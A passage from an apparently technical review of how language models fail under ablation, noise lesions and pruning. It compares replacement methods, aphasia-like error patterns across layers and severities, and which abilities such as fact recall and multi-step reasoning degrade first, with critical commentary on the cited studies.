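A researcher can also fix the dose directly by clamping the neuron on each prompt to $m - \lambda D/2$. Ahmad and colleagues did this in their main experiments and found that later components respond almost in proportion to doses between −1 and +1. Beyond −1 the response levels off, so a dose of −3 is not three times as harmful as a dose of −1. A dose outside the range may still give the neuron a value that is normal for it on other prompts. For example, zero lies outside the second pair's values, 2 and 4, but the same neuron has values in that region on the first pair.

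The method needs a matched opposite for every prompt and a signal that lies along a single line. True-or-false questions meet both conditions, but a request to describe a first job has no single opposite. The dose therefore can't be applied directly to free text, where repetition loops and invented words appear.

### The same cut with three replacements

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared replacements for ablated parts while looking for circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can perform a task when the researcher ablates everything else. They used a copying task and five models from Pythia, a family of small open research models. In the task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and it has to produce the target.

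An automatic search removed each connection whose resampling barely changed the model's output. In the 410-million-parameter model, about 4% of the connections remained. The circuits averaged 96% accuracy when the removed connections were given resampled values, about 38% with mean values, and below 1% with zeros.

Resampling had two advantages in this comparison. The search had used resampling to decide which connections to remove, so it had selected those that do little harm under that replacement. The second prompt also differed from the first only in its last five words, so at the first 16 of the 21 positions the borrowed activations were identical to the intact ones, and resampling changed nothing. The other two methods replaced activations at every position. The experiment shows that the effect of removing 96% of the connections depends heavily on what replaces them, but it does not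 show that resampling is always less harmful.

The choice of replacement also affected the study's conclusion about whether models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. The search found some connections only for words in one frequency band. Bayat Makou and colleagues added these to a core of connections that all the circuits shared and measured the change in accuracy. Under resampling, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more on the connections' own band than on the others, a statistically significant difference in all five models. Under zero ablation, the difference was at most 1.2 points and reversed in two models. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any model. The researchers attribute the advantage to the resampling procedure.

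Their results support that explanation only weakly. With zeros, the three largest models scored almost nothing on any band, so an advantage could not show up. With means, those models had an advantage of 5 to 7 points, which was larger than under resampling but not statistically significant. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added a band of very rare words, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three repetitions for every model. The choice of replacement therefore changed the result of the significance test, but may not have changed the underlying effect.

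The broader conclusion, that the extra connections help all bands in much the same way, depended less on which replacement was used. The gain in other bands was 81% to 97% of the own-band gain under resampling and 66% to 96% under mean ablation.

### Mean weights instead of zeros

Roll and colleagues tested whether their lesion results depended on using zero. In four layers of Gemma 3, at severities of 0.75 and 1, they replaced masked key, gate, up and down weights with the mean of the whole matrix, of the weight's row or of its column. They then compared the results with zeroing under the same mask:

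| Replacement | Size relative to removed weights | Median gap in KL divergence | Distance in text features | Agreement on the key–feed-forward contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-matrix mean | 0.2% | 2% | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| Row mean | 2.5% | 17% | 2.46 | 0.38 |
| Column mean | 4.9% | 55% | 2.70 | 0.40 |

The last column gives the cosine similarity between the contrast under each replacement and the contrast under zeroing, where 1 means that key and feed-forward lesions differ in the same direction in both cases. Replacing weights with the whole-matrix mean gave a contrast close to the one under zeroing, but this is a weak test because positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so the mean is almost zero and the two lesions are nearly the same. The row and column means are also small, but their contrasts matched the one under zeroing much less closely.

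Normalisation may explain why such small numbers matter. At complete removal, each kind of mean leaves a matrix that computes one number from its input and multiplies a fixed vector by it. The result is tiny but usually not zero, so RMSNorm in Gemma 3 can enlarge it to nearly its normal length, whereas a vector of zeros would stay zero. A block that zeroing would switch off may therefore contribute at almost full strength. This fits the finding that row and column means made the text vary more, especially at complete removal.

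These tests also differ from mean ablation of activations. Replacing every weight with an average weight does not make a component produce its average output, so the control provides little evidence about whether a more typical activation would have led to different failures.

### Noise that disturbs more than deletion

Noise may seem milder than deletion because every connection survives. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, multiplied each affected weight $w$ in one layer of a model that names pictures by a random factor:

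$$\widetilde{w} = w(1 + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

They varied $\sigma$ from 1.1 to 2.0 and the proportion of units affected from 10% to 100%. Deleting a weight corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1$, so noise changes a weight more than deletion does when $\varepsilon$ is above 1 or below −1. This happens to 36% of the affected weights at $\sigma = 1.1$ and 62% at $\sigma = 2$. The weight also changes sign when $\varepsilon$ is below −1, which happens to 18% of the affected weights at $\sigma = 1.1$ and 31% at $\sigma = 2$.

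For an output $y = \sum_j t_j$, where each $t_j$ is a weight times an input, noise on all the weights gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 \sum_j t_j^2$. Deletion gives $y^2$, which is on average $\sum_j t_j^2$ when the products have randomly mixed signs. The typical deviation under noise is then $\sigma$ times that of deletion. In units of the typical intact output:

| Replacement of all weights | Signal left | Distortion | Total deviation |
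|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fresh random weights of the same size | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noise, $\sigma = 1.1$ | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Noise, $\sigma = 2$ | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

By this estimate, even the mildest noise in the study disturbs the affected outputs more than deletion would. Re-initialisation also disturbs them more than deletion, because it removes the signal and adds a random one. However, deletion disturbs an output more than noise does if the products summed in it agree in sign. For example, if an output is the sum of a hundred products that each equal 1, deleting them all changes it by 100, but noise with $\sigma = 2$ typically changes it by only 20, because the errors partly cancel.

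Yang and colleagues also compared noise with zeroing. The random seed determines which units are affected. For each seed, they counted how many of 81 people with aphasia had naming errors that the damaged model could closely match. Across seeds, the count varied by 5.3% of its mean with noise and by 23.6% with a method they call "zero". They conclude that the choice of units matters much less under noise.

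But a third method, called "ablation", also set the weights to zero, and its variation was 9.5%. The two zeroing methods should have almost the same effect on the model, yet their figures differed by more than those for noise and "ablation" did. The three figures come from only ten, nine and six seeds respectively. The noise lesions also had more chances to match each person, because changing $\sigma$ creates a new lesion, whereas a deleted weight is zero whatever the noise setting. The larger variation under zeroing could be partly because there were fewer distinct lesions to search.

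## The order in which failures appear as severity rises

The most detailed evidence on how errors change as damage grows comes from Yang and colleagues, who used noise to lesion a picture-naming model at a hundred strengths in each layer. The kinds of error change with severity, but the order in which they appear depends on the layer, and the published accounts of the most severe lesions contradict each other.

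### Naming pictures under increasing noise

The model, LLaVA 1.6, joins an image encoder to a language model with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Yang and colleagues showed it the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test, which clinicians use to assess people with aphasia, and asked for a one-word answer. They used only the 158 pictures that the intact model named correctly. Each noise lesion changed the weights attached to a random share of one layer's 5,120 units (entries of the residual stream). Yang and colleagues tested ten proportions of units and ten noise levels $\sigma$ in each of the 40 layers, for a total of 4,000 settings, and ran each setting with 50 random seeds.

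A classifier sorted every answer into one of seven categories. It agreed with expert labels on 89% of 3,160 answers, but it had also learned from 3,160 labelled answers, apparently the same ones, so it may be less accurate on new ones. Two of the categories are correct answers and non-responses. The other five, with examples from the damaged model, are:

| Kind of error | Picture | Answer | Layer | Units affected | $\sigma$ |
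|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related in meaning (semantic) | peas | corn | 4 | 10% | 1.4 |
| Similar in sound (formal) | pear | Pair | 1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Related in both ways (mixed) | pen | Pencil | 0 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Unrelated word | tractor | Ideas | 10 | 50% | 1.4 |
| Invented word | tractor | sassd | 23 | 40% | 2.0 |

These examples come from five different layers, so they are not successive stages of one decline.

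Yang and colleagues multiplied $\sigma$ by the proportion of units affected to put all the settings on one scale, with composite severities from 0.11 to 2. Correct answers fell from 96.5% at the lowest severity to 0.6% at the highest. They fell below 50% at a severity of 0.73, roughly equivalent to noise with $\sigma = 1.5$ on half the units. Invented words first outnumbered correct answers at a severity of 1.21, or about the same noise on 80% of the units.

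Two lesions with the same composite severity can still disturb the network by different amounts. The estimate used earlier for noise, which assumes products of mixed sign, is that noise of level $\sigma$ on a fraction $p$ of the units moves a layer's outputs by about $\sigma\sqrt{p}$ times their typical size. Noise of 2.0 on 60% of the units and noise of 1.2 on all of them both have a severity of 1.2, but the estimated deviations are 1.55 and 1.20. As noise rose, correct answers also disappeared faster, with fewer intermediate errors, when 80% of the units were affected than when 50% were.

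Semantic errors, in which the answer is related in meaning to the target, occur mostly under milder ablations. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, a follow-up on the same grid of lesions, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of semantic errors across settings rose and fell with the rate of correct answers (a correlation of 0.65). It had almost no relation to the rate of invented words that resemble the target (−0.05). Semantic errors were therefore most common where the model still named many pictures correctly, though they made up only 2.3% of all answers.

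The share of invented words that resembled the picture's name in sound also fell, from 52% at the lowest noise level to 38% at the highest, with a decline at every step from 1.1 to 2.0. A word needed to share only one sound in the same position to count, so some of the remaining resemblance is probably chance.

### No response or invented words at the highest severity

Yang and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of the non-responses. When describing the charts, they say non-responses increase with damage and eventually dominate, but in their dose-response analysis they say non-responses peak at intermediate severities and then decline as invented words take over.

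Part of the conflict may come from a difference in scale. One chart covers lesions to 50% of the units, where the composite severity cannot exceed 1.0, so its strongest noise counts as an intermediate severity in the other analysis. But Yang and colleagues give the same description of lesions to 80% of the units and of the whole grid, and the difference in scale does not explain the conflict there.

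The evidence mostly suggests that non-responses decline as severity rises. At one combination of noise and proportion, invented words made up about 77% of answers, averaged over all layers, so non-responses made up at most 23%. This combination should lie above 1.21, in the upper part of the scale, because invented words far outnumber correct answers there. Non-responses would have to rise again beyond that point to be the most common failure at the top.

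Over the whole grid, 27% of the 37 million answers were non-responses and 21% were invented words. This is compatible with invented words leading at high severity, because the totals mostly reflect milder damage. Only 23 of the 100 combinations of noise and proportion exceed 1.21.

The model's probabilities also suggest that invented words come last. In the follow-up, Yang and colleagues measured how evenly the damaged model spread its probability over the vocabulary when it began to answer. Their measure, spectral flatness, is the geometric mean of the probabilities divided by the arithmetic mean. It is 1 when every token is equally likely and close to 0 when a few tokens take nearly everything. The average flatness for each kind of answer was:

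| Answer | Spectral flatness |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.27 |
| Semantic error | 0.39 |
| Mixed error | 0.39 |
| Unrelated word | 0.59 |
| Formal error | 0.65 |
| No response | 0.70 |
| Invented word resembling the target | 0.75 |
| Other invented word | 0.83 |

The follow-up also found that flatness and similar measures change steadily in one direction as damage increases. This suggests that non-responses tend to occur at somewhat milder damage than invented words, but the evidence is indirect because each figure averages over many layers and settings.

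An earlier analysis by the same team suggests the opposite. *Replicating Aphasic Picture Naming in Large Language Models* (Desai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that invented words separated from real-word errors when noise affected about half the units, and that non-responses became dominant under stronger damage. The follow-up describes the most severe settings as producing mostly non-responses and invented words, but doesn't rank the two. It also reports 10–25% correct answers at those settings, compared with 0.6% in the original study, so the failure rate at the highest severity is uncertain too.

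The "no response" category is another source of doubt because it includes descriptions and statements of inability as well as empty answers. Yang and colleagues tried two simpler classifiers based on fixed rules, which assigned 60% and 66% of the non-responses to the unrelated-word category and detected none correctly. A curve of non-responses therefore depends heavily on how the classifier treats answers that contain words but no name.

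### Averages over layers with different thresholds

Yang and colleagues describe the overall decline as graded. A smooth average can, however, come from layers that each fail abruptly. Suppose the model answers everything correctly until the damage to layer $l$ reaches a threshold $\theta_l$, and nothing correctly after that. The average accuracy over $L$ layers at severity $s$ is then

$$\bar a(s) = \frac{\text{number of layers with } \theta_l > s}{L}$$

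The shape of this curve depends only on how the thresholds vary between layers. In the following invented example, damage to layers A and B leads straight to non-responses, and damage to layers C and D leads straight to invented words:

| Severity | A | B | C | D | Average correct | Average no response | Average invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | correct | correct | correct | correct | 100% | 0% | 0% |
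| 0.6 | none | correct | correct | correct | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 1.0 | none | none | correct | correct | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1.4 | none | none | invented | correct | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1.8 | none | none | invented | invented | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy averaged across the four layers falls in even steps, although it collapses all at once in each individual layer. The averages also show correct answers giving way to non-responses and then to invented words, a sequence that does not occur in any single layer.

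LLaVA's layers differ enough for this to matter. Averaged over all noise levels and proportions, accuracy was 20.2% for lesions in layer 0 and 71.9% for lesions in layer 39. In the follow-up, some pictures were also consistently harder for the damaged model than others, whichever random seed determined the damage. Even the curve for a single layer could therefore be an average of abrupt failures on different pictures.

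Yang and colleagues argue in the follow-up that the transitions are smooth. They plotted about 200,000 combinations of setting and seed as separate points, which formed a continuous cloud running from correct answers to invented words. Each point averages over the pictures but not over layers. In the same paper, they describe the model's failure on difficult pictures as a "binary collapse" to no response or unstructured output. Both descriptions could be right if individual pictures fail abruptly at different severities.

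Averaging cannot explain every feature of the curves. In the invented example, non-responses never become rarer, because once damage to a layer causes them, more damage to that layer continues to cause them. If the average rate of non-responses really falls at high severity, more damage to at least some layers must turn non-responses into another kind of answer.

### Early and late layers

The order of failures depended on which layers were damaged. As damage to layers 30–39 increased, the answers changed gradually from correct to semantic errors to invented words. Damage to layers 0–9 led rapidly to non-responses and invented words, at lower severities and without a comparable stage of semantic errors.

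The semantic stage in the late layers is probably small. Even if every semantic error in the study had come from those ten layers, they would have averaged only about 9% of the answers there. Yang and colleagues found semantic errors mainly after damage to layers 17–29, when noise affected half the units. With the same proportion of units affected, correct answers survived damage to layers 25–39 until the noise exceeded 1.6, and invented words were concentrated in layers 28–39 at high noise.

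*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the naming study as a gradient in depth, in which damage to early layers causes failures to respond, damage to middle layers causes semantic errors, and damage to late layers causes invented words. Making the damage more severe by increasing the noise in one layer does not move a model along this gradient. The gradient is uncertain, since Desai and colleagues had located the invented words mainly in layers 9–21.

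### Depth effects in text generation

For comparison, Roll and colleagues studied longer text and used deletion instead of noise. Their Gemma model has 26 layers, and the four Llama and OLMo models have 16 each. They made about 2,500 lesions in the full sweep, and the scorer marked 112,426 responses to 20 prompts.

Roll and colleagues print samples in which Gemma fails in different ways on the same prompt, depending on which matrix they removed. The prompt asked for a description of a scene in which a boy pushes a girl. Without the key matrix in layer 12, the model repeated "The boy is pushing the girl." Without the gate matrix in layer 0, it produced "the" over and over. Without the up matrix in layer 8, it wrote vague sentences such as "She has a thing."

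All three samples come from complete removal, so they do not show the order in which failures appear as severity rises. The gate and up samples show an effect of depth, because both lesions silence a whole feed-forward block and differ only in the layer. One lesion produced a single repeated word, and the other produced grammatical sentences with almost no content.

Roll and colleagues examined lesions of 75% and 100% in the five models and found that several kinds of failure peaked at different depths. They rescaled the rate of each failure so that it ranged from 0 to 1 across the layers. Missing function words, missing word endings and short, simplified sentences peaked in the earliest layers. Unclear meaning, invented words and wrong words were concentrated in the first half of the network. False starts, halting text and phonetic misspellings peaked about 60% of the way through.

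Symptoms in the same category tended to vary with depth in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.23 for symptoms from different categories. But the rescaling hides how rare some symptoms are. Over all lesions, phonological symptoms had an average rate of 0.2%, syntactic ones 1.1% and fluency ones 1.4%, compared with 32.3% for the "other" category. When a symptom appears in only one response in 500, a peak may depend on a few marks.

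The effects of depth can also be confused with those of severity. Early lesions usually do more harm than late ones, so a symptom that peaks after early lesions could be typical of heavier damage. The two studies also agree little about depth. For example, invented words came mainly from lesions in the first half of the network in Roll and colleagues' models, but from lesions in the last third of LLaVA's language model. The studies used different tasks, models and kinds of damage, and neither separates the effect of a layer's position from the effect of how much the lesion disturbed the network.

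Roll and colleagues do not report which symptoms appear first as severity rises, but they found that the failure profile changed by a median of 3.7 percentage points between neighbouring severities. This is about as much as the average difference between attention and feed-forward lesions. Some of the change must reflect the amount of failure rather than its kind, and some may come from using a new mask at each severity.

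### From loops to punctuation

The clearest change of failure with severity comes from the control experiment in which Roll and colleagues lesioned the first thirteen layers of Gemma together. A smaller local model scored the responses to the 20 prompts:

| Lesion | Mean length | Responses with any symptom | Average rate of "other" symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, 75% | 22.1 | 100% | 80% |
| Gate, 100% | 1.0 | 90% | 62% |
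| Up, 75% | 40.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Up, 100% | 1.0 | 90% | 62% |
| Random weights, same number as gate at 100% | 26.5 | 97% | 72% |

At 75%, the damaged model still wrote at length, but its text was full of loops, stock phrases and digressions. The up lesion made responses longer than the intact model's average of 27.4. The rates are consistent with an average over three symptoms and 20 prompts, or 60 marks in all. If so, every response after the 75% up lesion was marked for all three symptoms.

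At 100%, the text collapsed to strings of punctuation, and the scored rate of "other" symptoms fell from 80% or 100% to 62%. The rate fell because most symptoms in the battery need some text to appear in, not because the model had recovered. A lone comma cannot contain an invented word or a change of subject, and a short response has little room for a loop. In another scoring of the complete gate lesion, the rate of repetition loops was zero, the same as in the intact model.

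The scores for these punctuation strings are probably arbitrary as well. The ratio of distinct words to total words was 0.05, which is what 20 copies of the same one-word string would give. If the 20 responses were identical, the scorer gave the same text different scores, finding symptoms in 18 copies and none in the other two. Judged by the rate of "other" symptoms, removing the same number of weights at random would look worse than removing the gate matrices, even though the random removal left text of almost normal length and the gate removal left no usable text.

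A count of symptoms can therefore rise and then fall while the damage only increases. Suppose a researcher ablates the gate matrices at 0%, 75% and 100% severity and plots the number of loops. The curve would peak at 75%, and comparing only 0% with 100% could suggest that the gate has little to do with loops. Measuring response length would immediately reveal the collapse at 100%.

A separate category for collapsed text would also help. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* uses one, though its purpose is to find lesions that imitate particular types of aphasia. Alongside classes for human speech, its classifier learned a class of "model scrambles" from 259 examples, including stray brackets and endless loops. The search removed attention heads one at a time until the text reached the intended class, then restored any heads whose removal was not needed. It succeeded in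 38 of 42 cases, and the other four produced scrambles. Because the search stopped removing heads once the text reached the intended class, it cannot show whether aphasia-like text normally comes before scrambles as more heads are removed.

The naming study has a different measurement problem. Its classifier gives each answer exactly one label, so the seven rates always add up to 100%, and one category can decline because another, such as invented words, has replaced it. The Text Aphasia Battery allows several symptoms per response, so all its rates can rise or fall together, and a decline can mean that too little text remains to score.

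### A clinical score under small lesions

In a third study, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured overall impairment. They damaged OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 layers of 64 experts each, and OLMo, a related model with ordinary feed-forward blocks. The unit of damage was a whole expert in OLMoE and a single entry of the feed-forward block's internal vector in OLMo.

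To choose the units, Wang and colleagues trained copies of each model on transcripts of people with either Broca's aphasia, which typically makes speech effortful and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, which typically leaves it fluent but with little meaning. The researchers multiplied each weight by its gradient (how the model's error changes as the weight changes), added up the absolute values over the training run, and ranked the units by the total. They then replaced the weights of the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of units with random numbers. In OLMoE, this was about 5 to 20 of the 1,024 experts.

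Wang and colleagues scored the models with the Aphasia Quotient, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines tests of spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. They used only the test items that work as text. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. The score fell steadily as the proportion of damaged units rose, whether the damage was to the selected units or to units chosen at random. Damaging the selected units lowered the score more than damaging the same number of random units, and the difference was largest at the higher proportions.

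Both intact models score just above 93.8, the clinical cut-off for aphasia, so losing about one point puts either model in the range clinicians call aphasic. Crossing the cut-off is therefore weak evidence of a language disorder. How steeply the scores fall as severity rises and how the damage compares with random damage are more informative.

The random control shows that the number of damaged units does not explain the whole effect, but it does not show why the selected units matter more. In OLMoE, an expert's weights can gather large gradients only if the router uses that expert, so the ranking probably favours experts that are active on many tokens. Random selection would include more experts that the tested prompts rarely use. Some of the extra harm could therefore come from how often the selected experts are used, regardless of their language function.

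Roll and colleagues increased severity by doing more damage within one matrix, whereas Wang and colleagues increased it by destroying additional parts of the network. Wang and colleagues' step from 0.5% to 1% keeps the original lesion and adds lower-ranked units, which may have different functions. If the kind of failure changed along this curve, the cause could be the loss of those added units rather than deeper damage to the original ones.

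The quotient would not reveal such a change anyway. Under the standard weighting, spontaneous speech contributes up to 40 points and each of the other three tests up to 20. A fall of 20 points could mean that the model has lost half its score for spontaneous speech, or that it can no longer repeat anything. Wang and colleagues print sample answers for only one question, at a severity of 2%. Asked "How are you today?", the intact model gave a polite sentence, OLMoE with damage to its Broca-linked experts answered "Yes", and OLMo with damage to its Wernicke-linked units replied "You are not an AI model." These answers illustrate different failures, but because they come from a single severity, they don't show which failures occur at lower severities.

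### More failure, a different mixture and a fixed sequence

The three studies support different claims, which are easier to separate in symbols. Let $r_k(s)$ be the rate of failure mode $k$ at severity $s$. The burden and the share of each failure mode in it are

$$B(s) = \sum_k r_k(s), \qquad m_k(s) = \frac{r_k(s)}{B(s)}$$

Failures become more common with severity if $B$ rises with $s$, and their mix changes if the shares $m_k$ change. Showing that failures appear in a fixed order requires defining an onset for each failure mode, such as the lowest severity at which $r_k$ reaches 10%. The onsets must come in the same order for different layers, masks and prompts.

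| Study | More failure | Different mixture | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, the order varies with the layer |
| Roll and colleagues, gate and up lesions | Yes by length, no by symptom count | Yes, between 75% and 100% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Not measured across severities | Not tested |

The naming study gives the strongest evidence that the mix of failures changes with severity. Semantic errors appear with mild damage, and invented words dominate at some of the severe settings. As the gate and up lesions become more severe, the output changes just as clearly, from looping prose to punctuation, but this evidence comes from one model at two severities.

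None of the studies establishes a fixed order of failures. The naming study comes closest. As damage to late layers increased, correct answers gave way to semantic errors and then to invented words, but with damage to early layers the semantic errors were largely absent. The order may also depend on the use of noise. Yang and colleagues report that setting weights to zero produced more extreme error profiles and fewer intermediate ones, though they inferred this from how well the damaged models matched individual patients and did not publish severity curves for it.

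A direct test would track individual prompts while removing weights from a single layer in small steps, without restoring any already removed. The order of failures could then not be an artifact of averaging over layers and prompts, and a change in the type of failure could not result from drawing a new mask.

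## Which abilities fail first when models are pruned

Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller or reduce the computation it needs. Engineers often prune a model to several levels and test many abilities at each, so pruning studies provide severity curves that lesion studies rarely have. The fraction of weights removed, called sparsity, is the severity of an ablation that targets nearly the whole network.

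Researchers lesion a network to see what goes wrong, often by removing weights at random, whereas engineers who prune one try to do as little damage as possible, so they remove the weights that seem to matter least and often retrain the rest. A pruning curve therefore shows how much of an ability survives under one method, which may be far more than survives random damage of the same severity.

### How pruning methods choose what to remove

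Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute value, $|w|$. It ignores the inputs that those weights multiply.

Activation-based methods run the model on a small sample of text, called calibration data, and try to keep each layer's output close to the original. If a weight $w$ multiplies input $j$, removing it changes the output by $w x_j$. Wanda, a widely used method, adds up the squares of these changes over the calibration text and takes the square root:

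$$\text{score} = |w|\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t x_{j,t}^2}$$

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. For example, a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 0.1 scores 0.05, and a weight of 0.1 with an input of size 2 scores 0.2. Wanda therefore removes the 0.5 weight first, whereas magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight first. SparseGPT, another common method, has the same aim but also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

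Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, score each weight by $\tfrac{1}{2}Hw^2$, where $H$ measures how sharply the whole model's error curves as that weight changes. They raise the sparsity gradually and train the surviving weights along the way. They also compared their method with older ones on LLaMA-2-7B. At a sparsity of 70%, perplexity on Wikipedia text was:

| Method | Perplexity |
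|---|---|
| Intact model | 5.5 |
| Magnitude | 44,000 |
| Wanda | 69.9 |
| SparseGPT | 26.0 |
| Magnitude, then retraining | 7.7 |
| Gradual pruning with training | 7.5 |

All five pruned models have lost the same fraction of their weights, so saying that an ability "fails at 70%" means little without naming the pruning method.

Engineers can also remove whole layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for a block of $n$ neighbouring layers that barely changes the residual stream. They compared the stream entering the block, $x$, with the stream leaving it, $y$, using the angular distance

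$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}\right)$$

which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. They averaged this over many texts, removed the block with the smallest distance and connected the layers on either side.

### Fact recall and learning from the prompt

An early comparison of abilities came from Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*. They wanted to separate what a model recalls from its weights from what it works out from its prompt. Using SparseGPT, they pruned four models of 13 to 33 billion parameters, from the OPT and LLaMA families, and gave them tasks that depend on the two sources to different degrees. For each task they found the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the intact level, in relative terms:

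| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Weights | 30% |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | Weights | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a passage | Prompt or weights | 50% |
| Search queries with a passage | Prompt or weights | 60% |
| Questions with a passage giving a made-up answer | Prompt | 70% |
| Linear classification from 32 examples | Prompt | 60% |
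| Imitating a small neural network from 32 examples | Prompt | 60% |
| Imitating a decision tree from 32 examples | Prompt | 70% |

Fact recall declined first, but how much earlier it declined depended on the pruning method and the model. With Wanda, the pruning limits were 30% for trivia questions, 40% for trivia questions with a passage and 50% for linear classification. With SparseGPT on two versions of Pythia-12B, the limits for the same tasks were 20%, 30% and 50%. Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of weights needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, whereas a smaller shared mechanism could handle learning from examples.

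Losing facts could itself help a model on the task with made-up answers, because a model that has forgotten the true answer has less to override. This makes the task less independent of fact recall than it seems. One pruned model, OPT-30B, did 9.7% better on it than the intact model.

Jin and colleagues also pruned the attention and feed-forward blocks of LLaMA-13B separately. On trivia questions, removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. On linear classification, pruning either type of block did similar harm. But the model's feed-forward blocks have about twice as many weights as its attention blocks, so the comparison doesn't control for the number of weights removed.

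### Multi-step reasoning in newer models

Jin and colleagues did not test problems that take several steps of reasoning. More recent studies have, and in several of them this ability fails before fact recall. Jang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without a passage:

| Sparsity | GSM8K | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
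| 0% | 87.6% | 25.9% |
| 70% | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

At 70% pruning, the model had lost two thirds of its accuracy in mathematics and a little under half of its accuracy on facts, though its perplexity had risen only from 6.9 to 9.0. The kind of error also changed as pruning increased. In one problem, the model had to calculate the pay of someone who worked 40 normal hours and five hours of overtime at $12 an hour. At 70% it wrote fluent arithmetic but added only one hour of overtime, and at 95% it repeated fragments of the question.

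*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found a similar order at 50% sparsity. After pruning with Wanda, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, but only 40% on reasoning tests. Qwen 2.5 7B, pruned with the same method to the same sparsity, kept 90% and 79%, a much smaller gap.

The opposite order appears in Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*. They used SparseGPT on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The four tests were MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts, here without a passage), AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), FOLIO (logic) and Temporal Sequences (working out when someone was free):

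| Sparsity | MuSiQue | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% | 63.3% | 78.8% | 100% |
| 30% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 6.0% | 56.7% | 73.9% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 70.9% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 65.0% | 95.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 11.8% | 12.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning, but the evidence is weak. The intact model answered only 13% of the MuSiQue questions exactly, each figure comes from one run, and AIME has just 30 problems. MuSiQue also requires reasoning, not just factual knowledge. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, exact answers on MuSiQue were too rare to show a decline. A score that gives credit for partly correct answers was the same at 50% sparsity as at 0%, while accuracy on AIME had already fallen from 66.7% to 30%.

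These newer models therefore do not all lose abilities in the same order. None of the three studies repeats the comparison between recalling facts and learning a rule from examples, so Jin and colleagues' result remains untested in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

Long outputs bring a further kind of failure, in which the model never reaches an answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examined a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems that the intact model had solved:

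| Sparsity | Correct | Never finished reasoning | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 3% | 8% |
| 50% | 68% | 19% | 13% |
| 60% | 20% | 72% | 8% |

Between 50% and 60% sparsity, nearly all the additional failures were responses that never finished. Of the responses that did finish, 84% were correct at 50% sparsity and 72% were still correct at 60%. The problems on which the model finished may have been easier, so these figures probably understate the damage to its reasoning. Still, a score that counts only right answers would treat a failure to stop as a failure to do mathematics. In related models, the chance of entering a loop also rose steadily with sparsity, and at 70% it was three to six times the rate in the intact models.

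### Removing whole layers

As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. A little retraining, which they call healing, let them remove slightly more layers before the drop.

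The model was changing even while MMLU accuracy stayed flat. After healing, its error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily as layers were removed, including at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Gradual damage can go unseen in a multiple-choice score because an answer counts as correct as long as the model rates the right option above the other three. If that margin shrinks a little with every layer removed, accuracy can hold until the margin disappears on many questions at about the same severity. Gromov and colleagues leave the cause of the drop open.

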